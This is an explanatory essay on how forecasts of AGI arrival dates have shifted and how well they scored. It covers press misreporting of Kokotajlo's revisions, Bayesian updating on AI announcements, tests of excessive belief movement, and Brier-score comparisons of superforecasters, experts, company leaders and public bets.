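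Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Reaching a horizon a third as long takes about 1.6 fewer doublings, which shortens the forecast by about six months if each doubling takes a constant four months. His forecast moved by roughly a year and a half overall, so his impression of one model may account for about a third of the change. That impression could well be right, but it is a judgement about what an automated coder needs, which METR's charts can't confirm.

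The update also gives a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that AI would soon automate their work. It cites Claude Code's rapid growth to more than $2.5 billion a year in revenue by early February. These reasons overlap, since the same improvement in coding agents could raise the METR scores, the revenue and the researchers' confidence.

Small changes in a forecast may reflect no new evidence. On LessWrong, a forecaster commenting on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland. After examining his numbers, he found that he was close to Lifland on both main milestones, and wrote that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". If rethinking can shift a forecaster's view like this, a change of a few months in someone's median is weak evidence about AI.

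The two forecasters' dates moved slightly earlier again in August, then much earlier in November after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues report that in August Kokotajlo put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. By 10 November, he and his co-authors all thought it likely to arrive in 2027.

### "AGI back to 2034"

Many readers heard only about the move to later dates. On 12 October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that in January Kokotajlo had revised his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. The revision was nine months old, but the article presents it as his current view, with the line "Now he's moved it."

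Further down, the same article gives the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence, so its headline has the wrong milestone. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian report based on *The Guardian*'s January coverage, gives the same dates.

The forecast probably wasn't Kokotajlo's either. In January, the AI Futures Project listed errors in press coverage of its new model, including in the *Guardian* story. Several outlets had attributed the default dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, but they came from Lifland's estimates. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI was December 2030.

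The starting date was also wrong. When *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode, the single year he thought most likely, and his median was 2028. The authors had considered delaying the whole scenario by a year, but decided that it would take too much work. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029 has a mode of 2027 and a median of 2029. Comparing their old mode with their new median would make the forecast seem to have slipped by two years, even if they hadn't changed their mind.

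Kokotajlo's median date for the same milestone, AGI, moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years rather than the seven reported in the headline. By the time the headline appeared, he had also moved his date for an automated coder earlier in two revisions, from late 2029 to November 2027.

Observer made a milder version of the same mistake in late April. It relied on the authors' self-assessment from February to report that they had pushed their AGI forecast back to between 2029 and 2032, but they had published earlier dates for AGI at the start of April.

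These articles show that coverage can lag behind a forecast and change its meaning. They may also move other people's forecasts, but that is conjecture. Metaculus's median forecast moved to an earlier date between July and late October, so Voss's headline had no obvious effect there.

Forecasters can also leave the conditions out of their own headlines. The November update by Lifland and colleagues is subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", but the forecast holds only if nobody deliberately slows down by much.

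## Deciding how far one announcement should move a forecast

Between 2020 and 2026, many forecasters moved their dates after news about AI. How far they should have moved depends on how much more likely the news was if AGI is near than if it is far.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. In 2027, a company announces that its AI has finished several month-long software projects without help. The forecaster thinks such an announcement was 90% likely that year if AGI will arrive by the end of 2036, and 60% likely if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 60%, or 1.5.

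To use this ratio, we convert the forecast to odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 20% chance means odds of 20/80, or 0.25. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, is then:

> odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The new odds are 0.375. Converting back gives 0.375/1.375, or about 27%.

The forecast rises by only seven points because the announcement was also fairly likely if AGI is far off. People who write "this is just what we would see if AGI were close" are counting the 90% chance of seeing the announcement if AGI is close, but ignoring the 60% chance of seeing it if AGI is far off. Both numbers are judgements. With 75% in place of 60%, the forecast would rise to 23%, and with 45%, to 33%. It is best to write both numbers down before the announcement, when nobody yet knows which answer would be convenient.

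### Repeated, expected and missing news

The table applies the same calculation to other kinds of evidence, always starting from 20%.

| Evidence | Chance if AGI arrives by 2036 | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One announcement | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Five independent announcements | 59% | 8% | 7.6 | 65% |
| Five announcements with a shared cause | 73% | 39% | 1.9 | 32% |
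| A result that almost everyone expected | 98% | 95% | 1.03 | 20.5% |
| No announcement all year | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 6% |

Multiplying the five ratios of 1.5 together is correct only if the announcements are independent, meaning that once we know whether AGI is near, one company's success doesn't change the probability of another's. If all five companies used the same new training method, the first announcement makes the others likely whether or not AGI is near. For the third row, we assume that each later announcement was 95% likely if AGI is near and 90% likely if it isn't. If the later announcements were certain to follow the first, they would add no evidence and the forecast would stay at 27%.

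Changes of opinion can also share a cause. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* imagines hearing one person after another announce a new belief, without hearing the evidence behind it. Each announcement is a reason to adjust your own belief a little, but you may well adjust it too far if you treat them all as separate evidence. That risk arises when five forecasters shorten their timelines after reading the same METR report.

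An expected result should barely move a forecast, because the forecaster has already allowed for it. The new forecast can be no higher than the old one divided by the chance the forecaster gave the result. Someone who was 95% sure of seeing a result can raise a 20% forecast to at most about 21% when it appears.

This is harder in practice than in theory. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith writes that a friend told him intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, and he did not doubt it. Months later, researchers put 25 AI characters into a game-like village, and he felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation too. He calls this an avoidable mistake, because he would have said beforehand that such an experiment was very likely.

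The absence of an announcement is easy to overlook because it doesn't make headlines. In the example, a year without an announcement should lower the forecast by 14 points, twice as much as an announcement would have raised it. Someone who reacts only to headlines will therefore drift towards earlier dates, even if each reaction is the right size.

### Why a forecaster can't expect to move in a known direction

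Before 2027 begins, the forecaster in the example should give the announcement a 66% chance (90% of 20%, plus 60% of 80%). The forecast then has a 66% chance of rising to 27% by the end of the year and a 34% chance of falling to 6%. The average of those two forecasts, weighted by their chances, is 20%, where the forecast started.

Under Bayes' rule, a forecast must equal the average of the forecasts that could follow it, weighted by their probabilities. If good news has an even chance of arriving and would raise a forecast from 20% to 30%, its absence must lower the forecast to 10%. A forecaster who would go to 30% with the news but stay at 20% without it expects to be at 25% on average, and should say 25% now.

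Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, named the principle in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). He illustrates it with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631, in which both fear and calm counted as proof of a prisoner's guilt. Some arguments about AGI also treat opposite results as evidence for the same conclusion. A sceptic may dismiss a high benchmark score as training for the test, then treat a low one as proof that AI has stalled. An enthusiast may see a new model as a sign that AGI is near, and a delayed model as a sign that the company has built something too powerful to release.

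The principle concerns the average move, so a forecaster can still know which direction is more likely. Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, and a 20% chance of arriving within ten years. After one year without AGI, the forecast for the original deadline should fall to about 18%. This fall is predictable, but it balances the roughly 2% chance that AGI would arrive that year and raise the forecast to 100%.

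Carlsmith points out that forecasters should still never think it more than 50% likely that their own probability will later double. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance by 2036 should therefore see at most a one in four chance of ever reaching 20%, so it is inconsistent for them to feel sure that the next few models will make 20% seem reasonable.

### Should forecasters "update all the way"?

People on forums often complain that others shorten their timelines a little at a time. A commenter on Chris_Leong's post about Metaculus kept seeing the phrase "if you are going to update update all the way". It means that someone whose forecast keeps moving in one direction should notice the trend and move straight to where it leads.

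The advice is right for anyone who expects, on average, to give a higher probability next year. But a series of past moves doesn't show that more will follow. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* gives the example of a forecaster who grows more worried about AI with each year that passes without a solution to the problem of making it safe. The steady rise is consistent because a solution could appear at any time and sharply reduce the worry. Jumping to the end of the trend would ignore that possibility.

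A forecast can also move steadily because the forecaster keeps counting the same evidence. The forecaster has then already moved it too far and should move it back, so extrapolating the trend would make the error worse. One user extrapolated the trend in Metaculus's medians and got AGI in October 2025, which shows how wrong such an extrapolation can be about the event.

Yudkowsky has also given nearly the opposite advice. In an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he tells readers who find a little evidence against a belief to "shift downward a little, and wait for more evidence". This suits weak evidence, but it would be bad advice about a result that removed the main reason for the belief.

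### Measuring whether forecasts move too much

Outsiders rarely know what likelihoods a forecaster had in mind. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, found a way to test forecasts without them. For a yes-or-no question, they measure movement by squaring each change in the probability p and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If forecasters follow Bayes' rule and start from sound probabilities, then over many forecasts:

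> average sum of squared changes = average fall in p(1 − p)

The announcement example passes this test. The forecast either rises by 0.073 or falls by 0.141, and the weighted average of the squared changes is 0.0103. Uncertainty starts at 0.16 and averages 0.1497 at the end of the year, so it also falls by 0.0103. Forecasts that swing widely without becoming more certain fail the test.

A forecaster who says 20%, 40%, 20% and then 40% has made three changes of 0.2, and their squares add up to 3 × 0.04 = 0.12. Uncertainty has risen from 0.16 to 0.24, which counts as a fall of −0.08, so movement exceeds the fall in uncertainty by 0.12 − (−0.08) = 0.20. If AGI then doesn't arrive by the deadline, the last drop from 40% to zero brings total movement to 0.28, and if it does, the total is 0.48. Across many questions that start at 20%, total movement should average only 0.16.

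One such sequence can't prove that the forecaster is irrational, though it looks bad. The evidence may have pointed one way and then the other, as it would if a company announced a breakthrough, withdrew the claim and then confirmed it. Augenblick and Rabin give an example in which two politicians take turns, with a one-in-four chance on each turn of a gaffe that loses the election. Whoever has just survived a turn is ahead, so a perfectly consistent observer's estimate of the first politician's chances alternates between 43% and 57% until one of them makes a gaffe.

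Very long runs of such swings are unlikely, so extreme cases do count as evidence. By one of Augenblick and Rabin's general bounds, a forecast that starts at 20% should have at most a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.2, which would take 55 swings between 20% and 40%. The bound is cautious because it allows for the worst case. For their main test, which pools many forecasts, they recommend a total movement of at least 3, or 25 separate sequences like the one above.

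We also can't apply the test to a list of median years. Augenblick and Rabin show that a series of expected values can swing by any amount and still be rational if we don't know how uncertain the forecaster was. Metaculus's move from 2032 to 2047 and back therefore doesn't prove that its users overreacted. To find out, we would need each user's probability of AGI by a fixed date, such as 2040, over the whole period.

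### Small steps and accuracy

Researchers do have such records for other subjects. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 forecasters in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. They gave probabilities on 481 questions, mostly about geopolitics, and could revise them at any time. The researchers split each person's questions into two random halves and used how the person revised forecasts in one half to predict their accuracy in the other.

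People who made frequent, small revisions were about half a standard deviation more accurate than the average forecaster, and those who made rare, large ones were less accurate by about the same amount. On a scale where zero is perfect and always answering 50% earns 0.5, the frequent revisers scored 0.29 and the rare revisers 0.43. The average person in the study changed a forecast by 20 percentage points at a time, while superforecasters changed theirs by 11 and revised much more often.

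Forecasters won't necessarily improve by taking smaller steps. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with every step up to 30% smaller, the final forecasts became up to 4% less accurate. Small steps were mostly a sign of a good first forecast, which needed little correction. Revising often did help, since frequent updaters started out no more accurate than others but finished more accurate.

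A one-hour training course, given to about half of the participants at random, also made their forecasts more accurate and their revisions 12% smaller. The course taught them to start from base rates and combine several sources, but did not tell them to make smaller revisions.

Slightly larger steps would have helped most forecasters, yet Augenblick and Rabin found about 20% too much movement in data from the same tournament. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) offers a possible explanation. It found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Someone who does both can move too much overall and still move too little when the evidence is strong. If AGI forecasters have the same habit, they should react less to most product launches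 and more to the rare result that contradicts the reasons behind their forecasts.

The tournament is only a partial guide to forecasting AGI. Half of its questions were open for less than three months, and forecasters could learn from their scores. Atanasov and colleagues also warn that their findings may not hold where large shifts are common, such as in professional sport or drug trials, where a few results provide most of the information.

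### Evidence that deserves a large move

A drug trial can change a forecast overnight because it tests the main thing people were unsure about. Some AI results could do the same. Suppose the forecaster thought there was a two-thirds chance that AI's inability to learn on the job was a lasting obstacle, and put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 5% if it was and 50% if it wasn't. Two thirds of 5% plus one third of 50% gives the forecaster's 20%.

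If agents then clearly learn several jobs over six months, the obstacle is gone and the forecast should go straight to 50%. Moving to 25% and waiting for more news would be a mistake, because the forecaster would already know that the other 25 points were coming. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* accepts the forum advice in this case. Here "all the way" means to 50%, the probability that the remaining reasons support, rather than to 100%.

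Forecasters can prepare by naming in advance the results that would change their forecasts. One commenter on the post had given a 30% chance that language models would stop improving as they grew, and regarded mathematics as a last "trip wire". After GPT-2, GPT-3 and the mathematics model Minerva, the commenter's median forecast moved from about 2050 to between 2030 and 2035. The commenter later admitted that this account was too flattering and that most of the foresight had been luck.

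A result can also justify a large change in the forecast because it would be very unlikely if AGI were far off. If the result has a 60% chance when AGI is near and a 3% chance when it is far off, the likelihood ratio is 20, and a 20% forecast that AGI is near rises to 83%. A surprising result doesn't change the forecast if it is equally unlikely in both cases, say 3%, because the ratio is then 1.

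How far the forecast should move also depends on how reliable the report of such a result is. If there is a 10% chance that the same report would appear even without a real result, because of leaked answers or a faulty test, the likelihood ratio drops from 20 to about 5, and the forecast rises to only 56%. If a second team confirms the result, with the same error rate but no shared source of error, the forecast rises to 79%. A surprising claim is therefore worth checking before the forecast moves the full amount, and a confirmation should move it much more than another article about the first report.

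METR's finding about the pace of progress at Anthropic could justify a large change in a forecast, but because of the redactions, outsiders should allow for a higher error rate than they would for a public test.

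## Scoring forecasts that have come due

A forecaster can react sensibly to every announcement and still be wrong, so we also have to compare forecasts with results. Nobody can yet do this for AGI dates in a way everyone would accept, but the same forecasters have also predicted benchmark scores, revenue and mathematical discoveries, and many of those forecasts have come due.

### Scoring a probability

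The usual measure is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is:

> Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is therefore 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. (Atanasov and colleagues used a version that doubles these numbers.)

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks included a question on when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores are 0.977², or 0.95, and 0.914², or 0.84, both terrible. If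 AI had failed, they would have scored 0.0005 and 0.007. The superforecasters' lower forecast could therefore have improved their score by less than 0.01 compared with the experts', but it made their score 0.12 worse.

A forecast that turns out wrong isn't always a bad one. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. (These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize.) None did, so he scores 0.36. But four in ten forecasts made at 60% should fail, so we would need many more of his to judge him. Another person in the collection saw "zero chance" that AGI would fail to arrive by the end of 2026. If it hasn't arrived by then, that forecast scores 1.

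### Superforecasters, experts and the public

The superforecasters did badly on the tournament's other AI benchmarks too. Across the Olympiad and three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, they had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while experts had given them 24.6%.

The superforecasters and the experts both expected far too much from green technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

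The newer forecasts from the institute's monthly panel have also mostly been too low. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared several of them with results in October 2026. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most others lower | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), 2026 | experts 14% | at least 33% soon after the survey closed |
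| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | about 4% | 5.7% |

The programming result looks especially bad for the experts, whose median forecast didn't reach 33% until the end of 2030. But the test had only 15 hard problems, as a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* pointed out. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together already solved three. Todd gives a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight of the 15.

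The time-horizon forecasts are the most recent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains that panelists answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the survey gave 1.5 hours as the starting value. Before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, at 3 hours 6 minutes. This passed the public's forecast for the end of the year and nearly reached the other two forecasts, with more than seven months to go. The experts' median forecast for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. Reaching eight hours from 3 hours 6 minutes would take 1.4 doublings, or about five and a half months if the horizon doubles every four months.

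### A more enthusiastic crowd

People who expected AGI soon did better on benchmarks. Around the end of 2024, 421 people filled in a forecasting survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress. Most had heard of it through the site's newsletter or its posts on X, and half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of 2025:

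| Quantity | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
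| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast is impressive compared with the panel's. These forecasters expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025, while about eight months later most of the panel expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. The forecast of 88% for SWE-bench Verified was too high, though flaws OpenAI later found in the benchmark may have made that score unattainable.

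The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on an old number for OpenAI, but the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8 times.

Cotra, who came third out of the 421, made the same mistake. She forecast $17 billion but was slightly too optimistic about most of the benchmarks. Her median for December 2026 is $110 billion, with a one in five chance of more than $300 billion. Since OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion by July without xAI, the result will probably be above her median again, though well within her range. Todd's median of $225 billion for the leading companies may be too high.

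### A mathematics problem expected in 2054

The widest gap between a forecast and a reported result is in mathematics. Todd reports that in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, and Todd thinks that could take several years.

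If the proof holds, the researchers' median forecast of 2054 was 28 years too late. To calculate a Brier score, we would also need the chance they gave to a solution by September 2026. If we assume a constant yearly chance, their median implies roughly 4% by that date, for a score of about 0.92. If the proof fails, their forecast and everyone else's remain open.

Other forecasters gave earlier dates. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, which is an easier condition. Todd gave only 7% by the end of 2027. McLau's forecast failed. If OpenAI is right, he missed by only nine months, though the solution came from a later model than he had in mind. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with predicting roughly what happened in a July 2025 forecast.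 Marcus had called that forecast "pure fantasy".

### Company leaders and forum users

AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. This rule is useful for interpreting their claims, but it is a generous way to score them because it allows up to three times as long as they predicted. It also comes from claims about the near future. In 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI better than almost all people at almost everything was likely in two to three years. The rule would turn that into a range of two to nine years, and nothing in Todd's review shows that it works over such periods.

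*2025 in AI predictions* judges the leaders more harshly. It marks as false Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but it rejects the number of lines as a relevant measure. The verdict therefore depends partly on what "90 percent of the code" means.

In 2024, Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. In 2025, he said that superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". He had moved the deadline by a year and become more certain. He defined superintelligence as "smarter than any human at anything", so even one ordinary job that AI can't do would make the forecast false.

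Forum and social media users did no better. One predicted that a faster, more reliable version of the AI agent Manus would replace half of white-collar jobs within six months. Another expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025, when the best score was 37.2%. Of the 12 predictions about 2025 that the round-up grades, nine overestimated AI. The only one marked fully correct is Marcus's prediction that no system would solve more than four of the tasks he had set in a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage.

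Nine of the 12 forecasts in the round-up were overestimates, whereas Todd found that almost everyone underestimated AI. The difference comes largely from how the forecasts were collected. The panel's organisers chose the questions, and every member could answer, including those who expected little change. The round-up gathers statements that people volunteered, and its author acknowledges that someone who makes a striking prediction about next year is more likely to expect striking progress. Anyone who judges AI forecasting by viral posts will therefore conclude that forecasters are too optimistic, even in a period when most were too cautious.

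### *AI 2027* and the State of AI Report

*AI 2027* made its predictions as a month-by-month story, so its authors grade it by how fast real events are moving compared with the story. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that events in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Todd cites that estimate in calling the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. A year of the story takes about 18 months at 65% and just over 13 months at 90%.

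The scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The authors graded their own work, but they have also published less flattering results, including the errors in their timelines model.

A good grade so far is weak evidence for the scenario's most controversial part. The grade covers the period before AI takes over AI research, when the scenario mostly continued existing trends. If events from April 2025 onward kept to 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, its ending would move from December 2027 to between April 2028 and March 2029. But the events of 2027 depend on a feedback process that hardly features in the graded part, so they could unfold at a very different pace. The speedup that METR found at Anthropic is the first result to test that process, and on that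 measure events were five months ahead of the scenario.

The State of AI Report more simply marks each prediction as a hit, a partial or a miss. Benaich's team gave itself two hits, five partials and three misses for the year to October 2026. One hit was the prediction that a Chinese lab would take the lead on a major leaderboard, which happened when Kimi K3 topped one for web development. One miss was the prediction that shoppers would make more than 5% of a major retailer's online purchases through AI agents, and that spending on advertising to those agents would reach $5 billion.

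Counting only hits gives a score of 20% for the year, while giving half credit for partials raises it to 45%. One partial went to a prediction that President Trump would issue an order to ban state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. He issued an order against such laws, but the court made no such ruling, so a yes-or-no score would count the prediction as a miss. Still, the team has not been especially lenient. It gave itself five out of ten the year before, and *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* judged that it could have claimed seven.

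Since 2018 the team has graded 69 predictions and counted 33 as hits, a rate of 48%. The predictions differ greatly in difficulty, so this rate doesn't mean that the team's judgement is no better than a coin toss. It was fairly safe to predict in 2024 that Nvidia's challengers would barely weaken its position. It was much bolder to predict that a video game generated by AI in real time would become the most-watched title on Twitch, the game-streaming site. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that to interpret forecasting scores in general, we need to compare a forecaster with other groups whose abilities we already understand. Without probabilities or rivals who answered the same questions, we can't tell from the 48% how skilled the team is.

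### The bet against short timelines

In April 2022, two researchers responded to the "fire alarm" post on LessWrong by offering to bet up to $1,000. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), listed seven achievements and bet that no more than one of them would happen by the deadline. Barnett later explained why he thought most of the conditions had been poor choices:

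| Condition | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a test of general knowledge | Guessing already earns 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% |
| A training run that used 10³⁰ operations or hardware costing $1 billion | The existing trend would have reached it |
| Over 90% on MATH, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | Faulty tests accepted some wrong programs |
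| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Probably easier than he had believed |
| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away reliably, at nearly human speed | Still a good choice |
| A Tesla that drives itself 100,000 miles with less than one major mistake | Not a very long distance, since most people drive further in a lifetime |

Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 at even odds on a deadline of 1 January 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger took a deadline of 1 January 2030 and risked $1,500 to win $500, so he needed to be at least 75% sure that two or more of the achievements would happen by then.

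These odds made the bet a poor test of the post it answered. The post put the chance of dangerous AI within three to seven years at a little over 30%, and somebody who believes that doesn't have to be 75% sure of anything on the list. Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. The terms also discouraged people who expected a catastrophe. They would have had to lock up $1,500 for almost eight years to gain $500, a return of about 4% a year, and would have little use for the money if they were right. The small number of takers therefore doesn't show that people with short timelines were insincere.

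Barnett began to doubt his side within three months, when Google's Minerva model scored about 50% on MATH. He then looked at the problems for the first time and found that many were simple calculations. The earlier record of 6.9%, which had made the test look hard, came from a version of the small model GPT-2.

Barnett conceded the bet on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4 came out and almost three years before the first deadline. GPT-4's average on MMLU was above 80%, but it wasn't clear that it had passed 80% in every subject. He conceded because he expected to lose and didn't want to spend years arguing with people who declared victory early. One reader had already suggested that a £900 million British supercomputer would meet the spending condition, and Barnett had to explain that only the cost of a single training run counted. Besiroglu did not concede until 23 December 2023.

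AI has since reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. A commenter on the fire-alarm post later counted all the benchmark and mathematics conditions as met, but not the robot or Tesla conditions. If that count is right, Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost both bets anyway.

### What the errors imply for AGI dates

People who underestimated AI's progress may also have put AGI too late, but the size of the correction depends on whether forecasts miss by a fixed proportion of the expected time or by a fixed number of years. These results can't settle which. Todd expected the FrontierMath score to reach 97% in 2030. It reached 94% about thirteen months after he made the forecast, roughly a fifth of the time he had allowed. The panel's experts put AGI in 2050, about 24 years after they answered. If AGI also takes a fifth of the expected time, it will arrive around 2031, but if it arrives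 four years early, as the benchmark score roughly did, it will arrive in 2046.

In Epoch AI's survey, respondents who expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate on its questions as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on questions that had resolved was unrelated to their views about the danger by 2100.

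One reason is that two people can expect the same scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about whether a high benchmark score brings AGI closer.

After Barnett lost his bet, a reader told him that he should now expect AGI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett replied that it depended on the definition. His median had moved from about 2030 to 2025 for AI that scores very highly on college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 for AI that radically transforms human life. He still expected regulation, war or other setbacks to delay the second milestone. He had already moved his dates substantially in *Updating my AI timelines*, before he conceded, so the bet did change his mind, but by much less than the reader thought it should.

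Forecasts about the wider economy have also held up better than forecasts of benchmarks. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and so far it hasn't. This is a reason not to assume forecasters underestimate everything about AI. But it is only weak evidence that AGI will arrive late, because people with short timelines made the same forecast. Todd made it while arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In 2025 Barnett predicted that US growth would stay below 15% in every year to 2029, and that *AI 2027* would look roughly correct until about then.

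Successful forecasts on which both sides agreed can't show which side is right about AGI. A question from the 2022 tournament may help more, because participants disagreed about whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, though Hadshar notes that only five AI experts answered. If Bostrom says yes, their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83. If he doesn't, both groups will score below 0.01, so the result will barely separate them.
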